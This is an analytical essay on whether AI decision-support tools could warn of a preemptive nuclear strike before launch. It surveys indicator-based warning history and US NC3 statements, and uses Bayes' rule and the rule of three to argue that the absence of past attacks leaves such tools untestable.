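# Automated early warning of a preemptive nuclear attack and the lack of data to test it

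## What early warning of a nuclear attack is and where software enters it

Early warning of a nuclear attack is information that another state has launched an attack or is preparing one, which a government receives before the first warhead lands. Most early-warning equipment detects missiles already in flight. Governments have also wanted to know before launch, and in the 1980s the Soviet Union ran a programme called RYaN to detect preparations for a Western first strike. Software may now help detect such preparations. But no state has ever carried out a preemptive nuclear attack, so nobody has a past case from which to learn the signs or on which to test the software.

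### Two kinds of warning

Launch detection is the use of satellites or radar to sense missiles in flight. In the American system, infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's engines within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missile through the middle of its flight, according to Cortino and Murphy (2026) in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. The United States finished a line of Arctic radars in 1957 to watch for Soviet bombers. It finished another set in 1961 that could detect ballistic missiles, and added satellites in the 1970s. These systems are all part of NC3, the network of people, sensors, command posts and radio links through which a president controls nuclear forces. An alert in the American system requires at least two independent sensor systems to agree, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Nuclear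 Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*. The sensors are used to detect a physical event, and whether a missile was in fact launched will be clear within half an hour.

Pre-launch warning is a judgment, made hours to weeks ahead, that another state is preparing an attack. There is no object to track yet, so the judgment is about intent, and the evidence might be bombers leaving their usual bases, a change in radio traffic, leaders slipping out of the capital or a report from a spy. The Pentagon lists this work under "situation monitoring", one of the functions of NC3. According to Cortino and Murphy's primer, situation monitoring draws on sensor data, commanders' assessments, classified intelligence and open sources. Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that even a correctly detected launch needs political and military context before anyone can call it a genuine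 threat. Pre-launch warning depends almost entirely on such context.

The usual terms don't clearly separate warning before a launch from warning after one. "Strategic warning" often means warning before a launch, but Saltini and colleagues apply it mainly to radars and satellites. They also include "unusual activity in an adversary's military posture" among the things such a system might detect.

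### Kinds of attack

A preemptive attack is a first strike by a state that believes the other side will attack within hours or days. In a preventive war, the attacker expects no imminent attack but would rather fight now than after its rival grows stronger. Writers often confuse the two. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, for instance, calls the bombing that the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged on President Kennedy in 1962 "preemptive", although its purpose was to destroy the Soviet missiles in Cuba before they became a standing threat, which is closer to prevention. The difference matters for warning because a preventive attacker can choose to strike when there is no crisis. A preemptive attack is partly a reaction to what the victim does, and its signs appear during a crisis, when both sides already have forces on alert.

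A bolt from the blue is a nuclear attack without a preceding crisis or visible mobilisation. The term describes how the attack looks to its victim, whatever the attacker's motive. In *Bolt Out of the Blue* (War on the Rocks, 2018), Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley remark that the warning signs of such an attack are visible only with hindsight. They complain that American nuclear crews train for a different kind of attack. In the typical exercise, political friction leads to a higher alert status and extra staff arrive before any missiles are launched. Pre-launch warning also assumes a slow build-up, since it depends on detecting preparations for an attack.

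Launch under attack means firing one's own missiles after sensors have detected an incoming attack and before it lands. Many texts call this "launch on warning", where "warning" means the detection of a launch. It is a response to an attack or to a false alarm.

### Why a government wants to know before launch

An intercontinental missile needs less than thirty minutes to reach its target. Detection takes the first few minutes, which leaves the rest for cross-checking the warning, calling and briefing the president, and making the decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, notes that leaders may have only minutes to decide under launch on warning, but days or weeks in other scenarios. A trustworthy warning before launch would give them days rather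 than minutes.

The weapons and the people in charge of them are also exposed. Nuño and Standley say a surprise strike would probably destroy all land-based intercontinental missiles, all bombers on the ground, and any command sites the enemy can target. Submarines at sea and road-mobile missile launchers are much harder to find. With a day's notice, a government can scatter its bombers, send submarines out of port and move its leaders somewhere safer. It can also ask the other side what it is doing, or offer it something. Or it can strike first, in which case the warning has caused a preemptive attack by the state that received it.

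Some states feel a greater need for early warning than others. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that a country can tolerate missing a sign or two of an attack only if it is sure of its second strike, meaning its ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. They reported that Chinese officials at the time feared missing a disarming attack more than they feared a false alarm, while American officials worried more about false alarms. These findings date from 2019, and China's forces and sensors have changed since then.

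### What software can do

A decision-support tool is software that gathers, ranks or interprets information for the people who make the decision. It can do four different jobs in pre-launch warning.

The most basic use of software is collecting and sorting information. A program can gather satellite images, intercepted messages, ship positions and news reports in one place, label them, and put what looks important first. An analyst can catch ordinary mistakes, such as a fuel truck labeled as a missile carrier, by opening the image.

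A program can also raise an alert when a preset sign appears. Analysts list indicators, which are observable events or activities they take as signs that an attack is being prepared, and the software monitors for them around the clock. Horowitz and colleagues liken this to malware detection, where a scanner looks for the known signatures of malicious code. The comparison makes the warning tool seem better grounded than it is, because antivirus makers take their signatures from viruses they have found, and there has been no preemptive nuclear attack from which to take indicators.

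Anomaly detection works without the list. The software learns from past records what normal activity looks like and flags any departure from it. If traffic at a warhead depot triples one night, the program can report the increase, and may detect it before a human would. It cannot determine whether the cause is an exercise, a leaking roof or a war.

Lastly, a tool can combine all its information to estimate the probability that an attack is in preparation, which is the disputed task. Sorting, alerting and anomaly detection all concern events that have happened and that somebody can go back and check, whereas a probability of attack concerns a plan that may exist only in a few people's minds. To compute it, a person or a training procedure must first determine how strongly each sign points towards an attack and how strongly towards something harmless.

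### The missing data

Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there is "zero actual data" on what would reliably indicate an imminent preemptive nuclear attack. They argue that this limits software whether analysts write its rules or it learns from examples. Rules can be no better than the knowledge of the analysts who write them, and analysts do not know what the signs would be. A learning system would have no examples to learn from. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that such a system could at best indicate that some behaviour was outside the norm, which is anomaly detection.

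They give two reasons why better surveillance would not close the gap. First, intelligence services can follow a large mobilisation, but they cannot tell from it what the leaders intend, and the leaders may not have decided yet. Second, a state preparing a preemptive attack may look much like one preparing to launch under attack. In a crisis, for example, country A might fear a first strike from country B and put its missile crews on alert and move its mobile launchers out of garrison so that it can respond. B's analysts would then see about what they would see if A meant to strike first, even if their satellites were working properly.

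The word "zero" applies only to attacks. There are decades of records of peacetime, exercises and crises that ended without nuclear war, and software can learn from them what the absence of an attack looks like. The only nuclear attacks so far, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, are no guide to preemption because they came at the end of a long war against a country with no nuclear weapons.

The paper also predates the large language models of the past few years, and its criticism was aimed at hand-written rules and systems trained on examples. A newer model might reason about an unprecedented attack from military doctrine and history, as a human analyst does, without training on past cases. But past cases would still be needed to test whether its reasoning was any good, so the paper's objection still applies to testing.

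Horowitz and colleagues thought such software could give leaders a better view of an adversary's operations, which could reassure them that no attack was coming and make surprise attacks harder to carry out. Their doubt was about the last step, estimating the likelihood of an attack from indicators.

### The public record in 2025 and 2026

American officials have said openly that they want AI in nuclear command, but not exactly where they would use it. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, told an intelligence conference in 2024 that AI would "enhance our decision-making capabilities" but must never make the decisions, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* reported. His written statement to Congress in March 2025 included, for the first time, a section on AI and nuclear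 command, control and communications (NC3). Saltini and colleagues summarise it as saying that AI is "central" to modernisation, for data collection and processing, sharing information with allies and decision support. Air Force and Space Force officials, in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, add intelligence processing, maintenance and logistics. Estimating the probability of an attack is not on this list, though "decision support" could include it.

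The official document that comes closest is the Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for bids with a deadline of 24 September 2026. The unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, wants software that combines live video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports, uncovers "predictive threat behaviors" and sends alerts with a confidence score to analysts or directly into automated workflows. The stated problem is space and missile threats in general. Much of the call reads like missile defence, and Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) presented it that way. The software must display data within five seconds of receiving it, which makes sense for objects in flight but little sense for a mobilisation that takes a week. But it must also store several years of data and read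 intelligence reports, which would suit watching bases over long periods. Bidders must document their training and test data so that the government can evaluate the models. They can do this for missile tracks, but they would have no real case of attack preparations to include.

Outside experts interpret this record differently. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that the integration of advanced AI into NC3 is already under way. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to let government nuclear laboratories test their models, which is a fair sign of interest but weak evidence about warning centres. Shanahan, writing two months later, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. That is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony, which Shanahan quotes, that Strategic Command "will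 use" AI to speed up decision-making, unless "directly" is read very narrowly. Shanahan considers indirect integration almost certain, through AI in related intelligence and surveillance systems whose products reach nuclear decision-makers. Those decision-makers may not know that AI contributed to the products.

Paul Scharre, a co-author of the 2019 paper, and Michael Depp said in a 2026 interview with War on the Rocks that nuclear uses of AI are for now "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Work on nuclear uses continues, for example in the cybersecurity of NC3. Meanwhile, the military has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for its operations in Iran. This suggests that the Pentagon is not rushing to automate nuclear warning. But pre-launch warning is a form of intelligence analysis, and the military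 can use a tool bought for conventional war to watch a missile base as easily as a tank depot. AI could therefore become part of nuclear warning without anyone having started a nuclear AI project.

The New Republic's article goes further than the officials by connecting AI with "left of launch" operations, which try to stop a missile before it leaves the ground, by cyberattack, sabotage or a strike on the launcher. The magazine traces the term to a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy, and reports that the first Trump administration's missile defence review expanded the idea about five years later. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected at the time that the review made attack operations part of missile defence, and that the result amounted to a first-strike capability. These operations depend on warning because anyone who means to hit a missile before launch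 must know, or believe, that a launch is coming.

The magazine cites Rhombus Power as evidence that AI will supply this knowledge. The company has a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for "strategic decision making". Stanley McChrystal, a retired general who advises the firm, has written that it predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than the American security apparatus did. By the magazine's count, one Rhombus product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, and 25,000 of them (78 per cent) proved accurate. The figure is of little use for judging a warning of nuclear attack, because it does not separate correct predictions that something would happen from correct predictions that nothing would, and the events included no preemptive nuclear attack. The contract and the company's claims are on record, but the magazine is inferring that such software informs American nuclear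 warning, or will.

It is unclear how much is secret. Saltini and colleagues write that "significant portions" of NC3 are classified, and they inferred from open sources what several of the subsystems do. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who until recently handled arms control at the White House, calls the integration of AI into each country's military "a well-kept secret". In the same conversation, Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, says that AI "has to be" throughout NC3 and expects it to greatly benefit early warning. A government that had built a tool to estimate the probability of a nuclear attack would have good reason to keep it secret, because an adversary who knew the indicators could avoid triggering them. The fact that no such tool is publicly known is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

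## What a reliable indicator of an imminent strike would have to do

Any tool for pre-launch warning needs indicators to work from. According to Grabo (2002) in *Anticipating Surprise*, American intelligence agencies began listing them in about 1948. Their lists set out what the Soviet Union might do before starting a war, such as calling up reservists or moving supplies forward. Cynthia Grabo worked on strategic warning for the US government from 1949 to 1980, and wrote the book in the early 1970s as a classified text for analysts. She says the lists draw on logic and long precedent, the adversary's military doctrine, and its conduct in a recent war or crisis. She writes that no amount of theory replaces observing what a country actually did. There are no such observations for a nuclear first strike. Warning methods developed through practice, and the National Intelligence University (2024)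 was still proposing a theory of warning half a century after Grabo wrote her book.

An indicator good enough to support a warning of nuclear attack would have to meet six requirements:

1. It appears before nearly every attack.
2. It rarely appears at other times.
3. Analysts can see it early enough for a government to act.
4. It adds something to what the other signs already show.
5. The attacker cannot easily hide it, and nobody can easily fake it.
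6. It means the same thing from one year to the next.

### What the requirements ask

A reliable indicator would have to appear before nearly every attack (high sensitivity) and rarely at other times (a low false-alarm rate). People often confuse the two requirements. Grabo writes that "while not all anomalies lead to crises, all crises are made up of anomalies". If anomalies precede every attack, a tool that flags them will miss no attack, but it will also flag a great many weeks in which nothing happens.

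Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) gave the problem its usual terms. A signal is a sign that points to a particular danger, and noise is the mass of irrelevant or misleading signs around it. She found that American officials in 1941 had plenty of signals of a Japanese attack but could not pick them out of the noise until afterwards. On the morning of the attack, for example, two privates at a radar station detected more than 50 aircraft 137 miles away, tested the set for faults and reported the sighting, according to War on the Rocks. Headquarters told them the aircraft were friendly B-17 bombers. The radar had worked, but the blip fitted two explanations, and headquarters chose the one that was more likely in peacetime.

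Grabo warns that even a great national mobilisation may set off only a small fraction of a long list of warning signs, and that intelligence collectors will notice a smaller fraction still. She accepts that a nuclear-armed state could in theory prepare a devastating strike with almost no visible activity, but reports that few analysts of her day expected such a strike to come without other military or political signs. They were judging how leaders would behave and had no past case to base that judgment on. Official opinion has since moved somewhat towards the possibility of surprise. According to War on the Rocks, the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review was the first to publicly acknowledge the possibility of a surprise first strike.

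Evidence of an attack often gets weaker as the attack approaches, according to Grabo's *Strategic Warning*, an article that the CIA released in 1994. The large movements of troops and supplies take place weeks or months ahead. Staff meetings, the issue of ammunition and the final order come in the last days and leave few outward traces, so analysts may even see a lull. The date is uncertain too. Grabo cites a study of 162 planned attack dates in which about 44 per cent of the attacks were late, 5 per cent were early and 51 per cent were on schedule. A nuclear attack could be even harder to time, because the missiles are already in place and the conspicuous early stage might hardly exist.

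Analysts' standards of proof can also delay a warning. In July 1950, reports began to arrive that Chinese troops were moving north towards Korea. The specialists who kept the official map of enemy units moved a unit on the map only once they could identify it, and they did not accept that six armies were in Manchuria until about October. Grabo estimates that this delayed the warning by at least six weeks. A looser standard would have produced the warning sooner, but also more false warnings. Counting attacks only as caught or missed hides such delays. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues that warning falls on a spectrum from full success to complete failure.

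A reliable indicator must add evidence beyond what the other indicators provide. Suppose two signs are each ten times as probable before an attack as at other times. If they occur independently, seeing both is a hundred times as probable before an attack. If the second follows automatically from the first, seeing both is still only ten times as probable. Grabo observes that a major national decision sets off actions in many fields at once, and she recommends recording them in a chronology to show the pattern. But a program that combines many indicators could count the effects of one decision as independent evidence. For example, an order to raise the alert level might fill a ministry car park, increase radio traffic and send fuel trucks to a base, and all three signs would be evidence of the same order.

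Concealment has worked on a large scale. In 1962 the Soviet Union moved thousands of troops to Cuba, with the equipment for whole missile regiments, and Grabo reports that no rumour of it reached the West from inside the Soviet Union. American analysts got their information from ships at sea and from Cuba itself. An adversary can also deceive by producing misleading signs. It might stage false alarms until operators grew reluctant to report one, or pass off a high-altitude nuclear explosion as a meteorite, as War on the Rocks suggests. Grabo trusts military signs partly because a government that only wants to look threatening has cheaper ways to do it than calling up half a million reservists. But driving a few missile launchers out of their garrison costs far less and would work as a bluff.

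An indicator can become unreliable over time. Grabo calls the Chinese intervention in Korea invaluable to study but not a sure guide to what China would do in a later war, because its forces and procedures had changed. American agencies refined their lists of Soviet indicators after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. If a state that had always kept its mobile missiles in garrison began sending them on routine patrols, a launcher on the road would become weak evidence of an imminent strike, but a program trained on the earlier records would still count it as a warning sign.

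### Why a rare event defeats a good alarm

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the chance that attack preparations are under way once an alarm has sounded. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the sensitivity and *f* for the false-alarm rate. Then

P(attack preparations | alarm) = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The numerator is the chance of a true alarm on a given day, and the denominator is the chance of any alarm that day, true or false. Equivalently, the odds of an imminent strike after an alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, *s*/*f*.

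The following figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that attack preparations are under way on 1 day in 100,000, and that a tool flags 95 per cent of such days and 0.1 per cent of all others. In ten million days, the tool would flag 95 of the 100 days with real preparations and raise about 10,000 false alarms on the rest. It would look excellent in daily use, because a false alarm would occur only about once in three years, but each alarm would mean only about a 0.9 per cent chance that an attack was in preparation.

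An alarm during a crisis may be no more likely to be correct than one at a calmer time, even though an attack is more likely. In a crisis the adversary's leaders meet at night, its forces go on alert and its radio traffic changes, whether or not it means to attack, so false alarms can become more frequent too. Suppose the base rate of attack rises a hundredfold, to 1 day in 1,000, and the false-alarm rate also rises a hundredfold, to 10 per cent. The likelihood ratio then falls from 950 to 9.5, which cancels out the rise in the base rate.

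| Illustrative case | Base rate per day | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Chance of attack preparations after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 0.1% | about 0.9% |
| Crisis, with more false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 10% | about 0.9% |
| Crisis, false alarms unchanged | 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | about 49% |

The last row shows how strongly the probability that an alarm is true depends on the false-alarm rate. Sensitivity matters much less. In ordinary times, raising it to 100 per cent would increase that probability only from 0.94 to 0.99 per cent. For an alarm in ordinary times to be as likely true as false, the tool would need a likelihood ratio of about 100,000, which at 95 per cent sensitivity allows one false alarm in nearly three centuries.

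Sensitivity matters more when the tool gives no alarm. In the crisis with more false alarms, a day without an alarm lowers the chance of attack preparations from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 18,000. That would be useful to know, but if the true sensitivity were 50 per cent, the chance would fall only to about 1 in 1,800. A government reassured by the absence of an alarm would be relying on a sensitivity that nobody has been able to measure.

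The base rate is a guess too. If it were ten times higher in ordinary times, an alarm would mean about a 9 per cent chance of an attack, and if it were ten times lower, about 0.1 per cent. American analysts who experimented with Bayes' rule during the Cold War had a milder form of this problem. Grabo notes that people who start from different odds will end with different odds even if they read the evidence the same way, and that an analyst who dislikes the result can adjust his ratios until it matches his feelings. Her sample starting figures are 20 per cent for an attack in force, 30 per cent for a limited attack and 50 per cent for none. From a start of 20 per cent, one alarm from even the tool with the 10 per cent false-alarm rate would raise the probability to 70 per cent. In her historical example, too, war was already plausible. Analysts later applied the rule to the evidence of mid-November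 1950, when American troops had been in contact with Chinese units for about three weeks, and got odds of 3 to 1 that China would intervene in force in Korea.

### The main families of signs

Most proposals for detecting preparations for an attack rely on signs from the leadership, the armed forces, communications or civil defence. All four appear in the KGB's catalogue of 292 indicators for RYaN, which *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer) describes.

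A warning of attack ultimately concerns what leaders decide, and outsiders see almost none of that process. They instead watch for indirect signs such as long meetings, cancelled trips and the whereabouts of the president's aircraft. "Protracted high-level leadership meetings" is a typical entry on American lists of warning indicators, but Grabo points out that unrest at home can produce the same meetings. Experienced people sometimes sense a change that is not on any list. A few weeks before the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, General Lucius Clay, the American military governor in Germany, cabled Washington that war might come "with dramatic suddenness". He added that he had no data to support the feeling. The blockade did not lead to war, so it is debatable how good his warning was.

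Analysts can instead ask whether an attack would make sense to the other side. Grabo suggests asking whether the leadership is committed to its goal, whether force could achieve it, whether the military capability exists, whether the alternatives have run out, and whether the risk is tolerable. For the invasion of Czechoslovakia, she answers yes to all five. For a nuclear strike on a country that can retaliate, the answer about risk will almost always be no, so analysts will almost always judge an attack unlikely, and they will almost always be right. But a leader contemplating preemption believes that the missiles are coming anyway, and compares the risk of striking with the risk of waiting. Analysts who don't know that he believes this will judge an attack unlikely even when he is about to order one.

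Force readiness and dispersal are the most visible indicators. Satellites can photograph bombers leaving a base, and Grabo argues that real preparations differ from an exercise because they include steps, usually hurried, that no one takes in peacetime. She admits exceptions, such as North Korea, which prepared its attack of June 1950 without visible urgency. American intelligence took the preparations it did detect for exercises. A long wait can also mislead analysts, because some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been ready near the border since May. These cases all concern armies, which have to mobilise before they can invade. A state that keeps some of its nuclear missiles on daily alert can fire them without mobilising, so there might be no change in readiness to detect before a small or sudden strike. Such changes would also appear constantly in a crisis.

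Analysts do not know whether communications traffic should rise or fall before an attack. An attack requires orders, which could mean more messages, but armies often impose strict radio discipline beforehand, which means fewer. A list of indicators that counts both as suspicious will match a large share of ordinary days. Routine modernisation adds more matches. The KGB's catalogue included "significant changes in communications", and in October 1983 NATO trained more than 50 officers in new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, with a message format that it first practised in an exercise the following month. Schaefer and colleagues list this among the activities that fitted the Soviet indicators. Because codes and formats change every few years for routine reasons, records of past traffic also become outdated quickly.

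Civil defence is an ambiguous indicator, because evacuation may be more common when a government fears an attack than when it plans one. Moving a city's population to shelters is expensive, conspicuous and rare in peacetime, so nobody would do it as a bluff. But an attacker who counts on surprise has a strong reason not to do it, while a government that fears being hit has every reason to. The KGB told its officers in London to report on evacuation sites, shelters and even the amount of blood held in blood banks, but smaller measures such as collecting blood have many peaceful causes.

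### The leader who has not yet decided

Frank Denny, who directed the American interagency warning staff in the early 1960s, set out the reasoning behind all indicator work in a manuscript that Grabo quotes. The enemy decides to attack, makes a plan and carries out the preparations. Analysts detect fragments of the preparations, reconstruct the plan from them and infer the decision. Denny saw that this inference requires the enemy to have made a decision first, because there cannot be preparations for something the enemy "has no conscious design of doing".

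In a nuclear crisis, a leader may put his forces on alert out of fear, before deciding whether to attack. Satellites may record the alert correctly, but even better satellites could not detect an intention that does not yet exist. An estimate made at that moment would have to predict the leader's decision, which may depend on what the watching government does next, including how it responds to the estimate.

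Grabo rejects this argument, insisting that "actions flow from decisions, not decisions from actions." She thinks analysts who report that a deployment strengthens the enemy "if he should decide" to attack are avoiding a judgment. To illustrate the mistake, she imagines the German High Command in the spring of 1944 looking across the Channel at the Allied build-up and wondering whether the Allies had reached a decision. The example works well for invasions, because nobody assembles an army of that size before deciding what to use it for.

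Inferring a decision to attack from preparations works poorly for missiles, which governments build and keep ready for decades in order not to fire them. Some of Grabo's cases also show that a country can prepare for war without having firmly decided on it. In 1962 the United States prepared to attack the Soviet missile bases in Cuba, but its intention was conditional, and it did not attack because the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw the missiles. In October 1950 China told the Indian ambassador that it would enter the Korean War if American and UN forces crossed the 38th parallel. Grabo thinks China then delayed intervening mainly for military reasons, but she concedes that even with hindsight she cannot prove it had irrevocably decided by that date.

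A plan for a preemptive attack would depend on a condition such as "if we conclude that they are about to strike". A government can hold such a plan for years in peacetime, and its preparations do not show whether the condition has been met. If its forces go on alert and the leader then stands them down, an alarm raised during the alert is hard to classify as true or false.

### Readiness to strike and readiness to retaliate

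The other major obstacle, which remains even after the leader has made up his mind, is that a state preparing to strike first may look much like one preparing to launch under attack. If a sign is 95 per cent probable in both cases, the likelihood ratio between them is one, so by Bayes' rule seeing it does not change the odds of one against the other. The sign can still distinguish both cases from normal conditions.

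This similarity alone could produce the high false-alarm rate in the illustrative crisis. Suppose that the adversary prepares its forces to retaliate on one crisis day in ten, and that the tool cannot tell those preparations from preparations for a first strike. It flags 95 per cent of those days and, as before, 0.1 per cent of the others, so its overall false-alarm rate is about 9.6 per cent. The rate is higher than in peacetime because the adversary has begun, for defensive reasons, the kind of activity the tool was built to detect, not because the tool has got worse.

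Analysts have more evidence to work with before a conventional invasion, because the attacking army brings troops and supplies forward. One of Grabo's questions is whether the build-up is as large as the adversary's doctrine requires for an offensive. Even so, she cautions that large preparations may be defensive, or may mean only that a government fears being drawn into a war. Long-range missiles don't need to move forward, and a launcher on a forest road could be there to strike first or to retaliate, depending on its crew's orders and plans.

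Preparations to retaliate look most like preparations to attack when a state's forces are most vulnerable. Horowitz and colleagues cite Thomas Schelling, who held that the nuclear balance is stable only when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back by striking first. A state with secure submarines at sea can leave much of its force at ordinary readiness in a crisis, but a state without them must be able to fire within minutes to retaliate at all, which makes its posture resemble an attacker's. Such vulnerable states also want early warning most, and if two of them faced each other, each would give the other false signs of attack.

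### Orders and agents

An authentic attack order, or a report from an agent in the room where the leader gave it, would overcome both obstacles because it shows a decision directly and distinguishes a first strike from retaliation. Such evidence would be valuable even if it were rarely available before an attack. Suppose that spies would obtain the order in only a tenth of real cases, and that a convincing but false one turned up on one day in a million. On the illustrative base rate for ordinary times, obtaining one such order would raise the estimated chance of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 2. Not obtaining one would barely lower the estimate, since spies would miss the order in nine attacks out of ten.

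A well-placed agent would be hard to get. Grabo calls penetrating the enemy's decision-making the highest goal of every espionage service, but says that analysts are most unlikely to have such access and that it is easily lost. Few people would know of a nuclear first strike in advance. Grabo puts the usual gap between the final order and a conventional attack at no more than a few hours, so the agent would need both a place at headquarters and a fast, safe way to send a message. In Vietnam, captured papers and prisoners sometimes revealed the enemy's plans for a whole season, but the two sides were already fighting there, and before a first strike there would be no battlefield to capture them on. The enemy can also plant human reports. For at least a year before June 1950, American intelligence received about one report a month that North Korea would attack on a given date, and Grabo suspects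 that North Korean or Soviet intelligence may have supplied most or all of them.

Even an excellent source's warnings can prove wrong if the attacker changes the plan. Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy head of German counter-intelligence, told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin about nearly every date that Hitler set for invading the Netherlands, beginning with 12 November 1939. Hitler reportedly postponed the western offensive 29 times, often at the last minute, so Oster's warnings looked like false alarms once the dates had passed, even though they described real decisions. He gave a week's notice of the final date, 10 May 1940, but the Dutch did not put their forces on alert.

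## Why history cannot test the indicators

To test an indicator, an analyst would count how often it appeared before attacks and how often it appeared when no attack was coming. The first count is impossible because no preemptive nuclear attack has taken place. Hiroshima and Nagasaki cannot serve as examples, since Japan had no nuclear weapons. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) adds that Japan did not know such weapons existed, so the United States could not have forced a surrender by threatening to use them. Governments today know what weapons the other side has, so they would behave differently before an attack than governments did in 1945.

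No preemptive nuclear attack has occurred since 1949. That record puts a loose upper limit on the base rate in Bayes' rule and allows a fair estimate of the false-alarm rate in peacetime. It gives no information about sensitivity, the probability that the indicators would detect a real attack.

### How high the base rate could be

Good forecasters often start from how frequently an event has happened. For nuclear war that frequency is zero, although the risk obviously is not, as CNN (2022) points out. A more useful approach is to ask how high the yearly risk could have been without making the long quiet spell very surprising. If the chance of an attack is *p* every year, and the years are independent of one another, the chance of *n* years without an attack is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that to 5 per cent gives an upper limit on *p* at 95 per cent confidence:

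(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* applies the exact formula to small medical trials in which no patient has suffered a given side effect. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. There were no preemptive nuclear attacks in the 77 years between 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second state with a nuclear bomb, and 2026. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3.9 per cent on the annual risk, and the exact formula gives 3.8 per cent. The record is compatible with any risk from close to zero up to, just about, an average of one attack every 26 years.

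| Assumed chance of an attack per year | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% |
| 3.8% | 5% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

The quiet years are strong evidence against a risk of 10 per cent a year. But they are only about twice as probable if the risk is 0.1 per cent as if it is 1 per cent, and almost equally probable at 0.1 and 0.01 per cent. A single estimate can be had from a formula of Laplace's, which adds one imaginary attack and one imaginary quiet year to the data. It gives 1 in 79, or 1.3 per cent a year, but without the imaginary attack the estimate would be zero.

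This uncertainty makes it hard to know how often an alarm would be right. The illustrative tool flags 95 per cent of days with attack preparations and 0.1 per cent of other days. If every attack takes ten days to prepare and there are 3.9 attacks per century, preparations would be under way on about 1 day in 940, and an alarm would be right about half the time. If attacks were a hundred times rarer, it would be right about 1 per cent of the time. Nobody can tell from 77 years without an attack which rate is closer to the truth. The rule of three also limits only the rate of attacks that governments carried out, while the base rate in Bayes' rule should include any that they prepared but called off.

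The calculation falsely assumes that the risk was the same every year. Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, argues that the yearly probability of nuclear war certainly dropped after 1990, when tension between the United States and Russia eased, and may since have risen quite a bit. He adds that striking first was a very poor option when missiles could hit a city but not a missile silo, and that more accurate missiles have made it less poor. If the risk varied, the years without nuclear war limit its average over the whole period but not its value in any one year. Those years are compatible with a one-in-two chance of nuclear war in October 1962, and they imply nothing in particular about the risk in 2026.

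The years are also not independent, so 77 years amount to fewer than 77 separate trials. A frightening crisis may make leaders more careful for a decade, or it may start an arms build-up that makes the next crisis worse.

An analyst could try to improve the calculation by using only years that resemble the present, but this raises the upper limit on the chance of attack. Ten comparable years without an attack give an upper limit of 26 per cent a year. The analyst could also count crises instead of years, since a preemptive attack by definition needs a crisis. The Carnegie Endowment finds only a handful of crises since 1945 in which nuclear use was even remotely plausible. If there were five, the upper limit would be 45 per cent per crisis.

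The years without nuclear war offer limited reassurance for another reason. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, showed that people cannot infer from the Earth's survival that Earth-destroying disasters are rare, because nobody would be alive to observe that one had happened. The argument applies only partly to nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors who could record it.

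### Sensitivity

If a tool has an unknown sensitivity *s*, the probability that it catches *k* out of *n* attacks is proportional to *s*^*k* × (1 − *s*)^(*n* − *k*). With no attacks, *n* and *k* are both zero and the expression equals 1 for every value of *s*. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the analyst's earlier belief unchanged. An analyst who began with a uniform prior, meaning that he thought every sensitivity from 0 to 100 per cent equally plausible, still thinks so after 77 years. His best guess is 50 per cent, and his 95 per cent range runs from 2.5 to 97.5 per cent. A colleague who began by believing that the tool would catch nine attacks in ten still believes it, although the record provides no evidence for that belief.

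By the same arithmetic, a tool would have to face 29 attacks and catch them all to show with 95 per cent confidence that its sensitivity is at least 90 per cent. A tool with a sensitivity of exactly 90 per cent would catch 28 attacks in a row with a probability of 5.2 per cent, and 29 in a row with a probability of 4.7 per cent. If the tool missed one attack, the number needed would rise to 46. Even showing that it catches at least half of all attacks would take five attacks without a miss. At the highest yearly rate compatible with the quiet years, 29 preemptive nuclear attacks would take more than 700 years. Nor can anyone stage a genuine decision to attack in order to test the tool, the way engineers use test missiles to try out a launch detector.

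Building the tool would take more cases than testing it. The KGB's catalogue for RYaN had 292 indicators, and a program would need examples of attacks to learn how much weight to give each one. A rough rule of thumb in statistics is ten events per variable, which would mean 2,920 attacks. In practice, somebody has to choose the weights by judgment.

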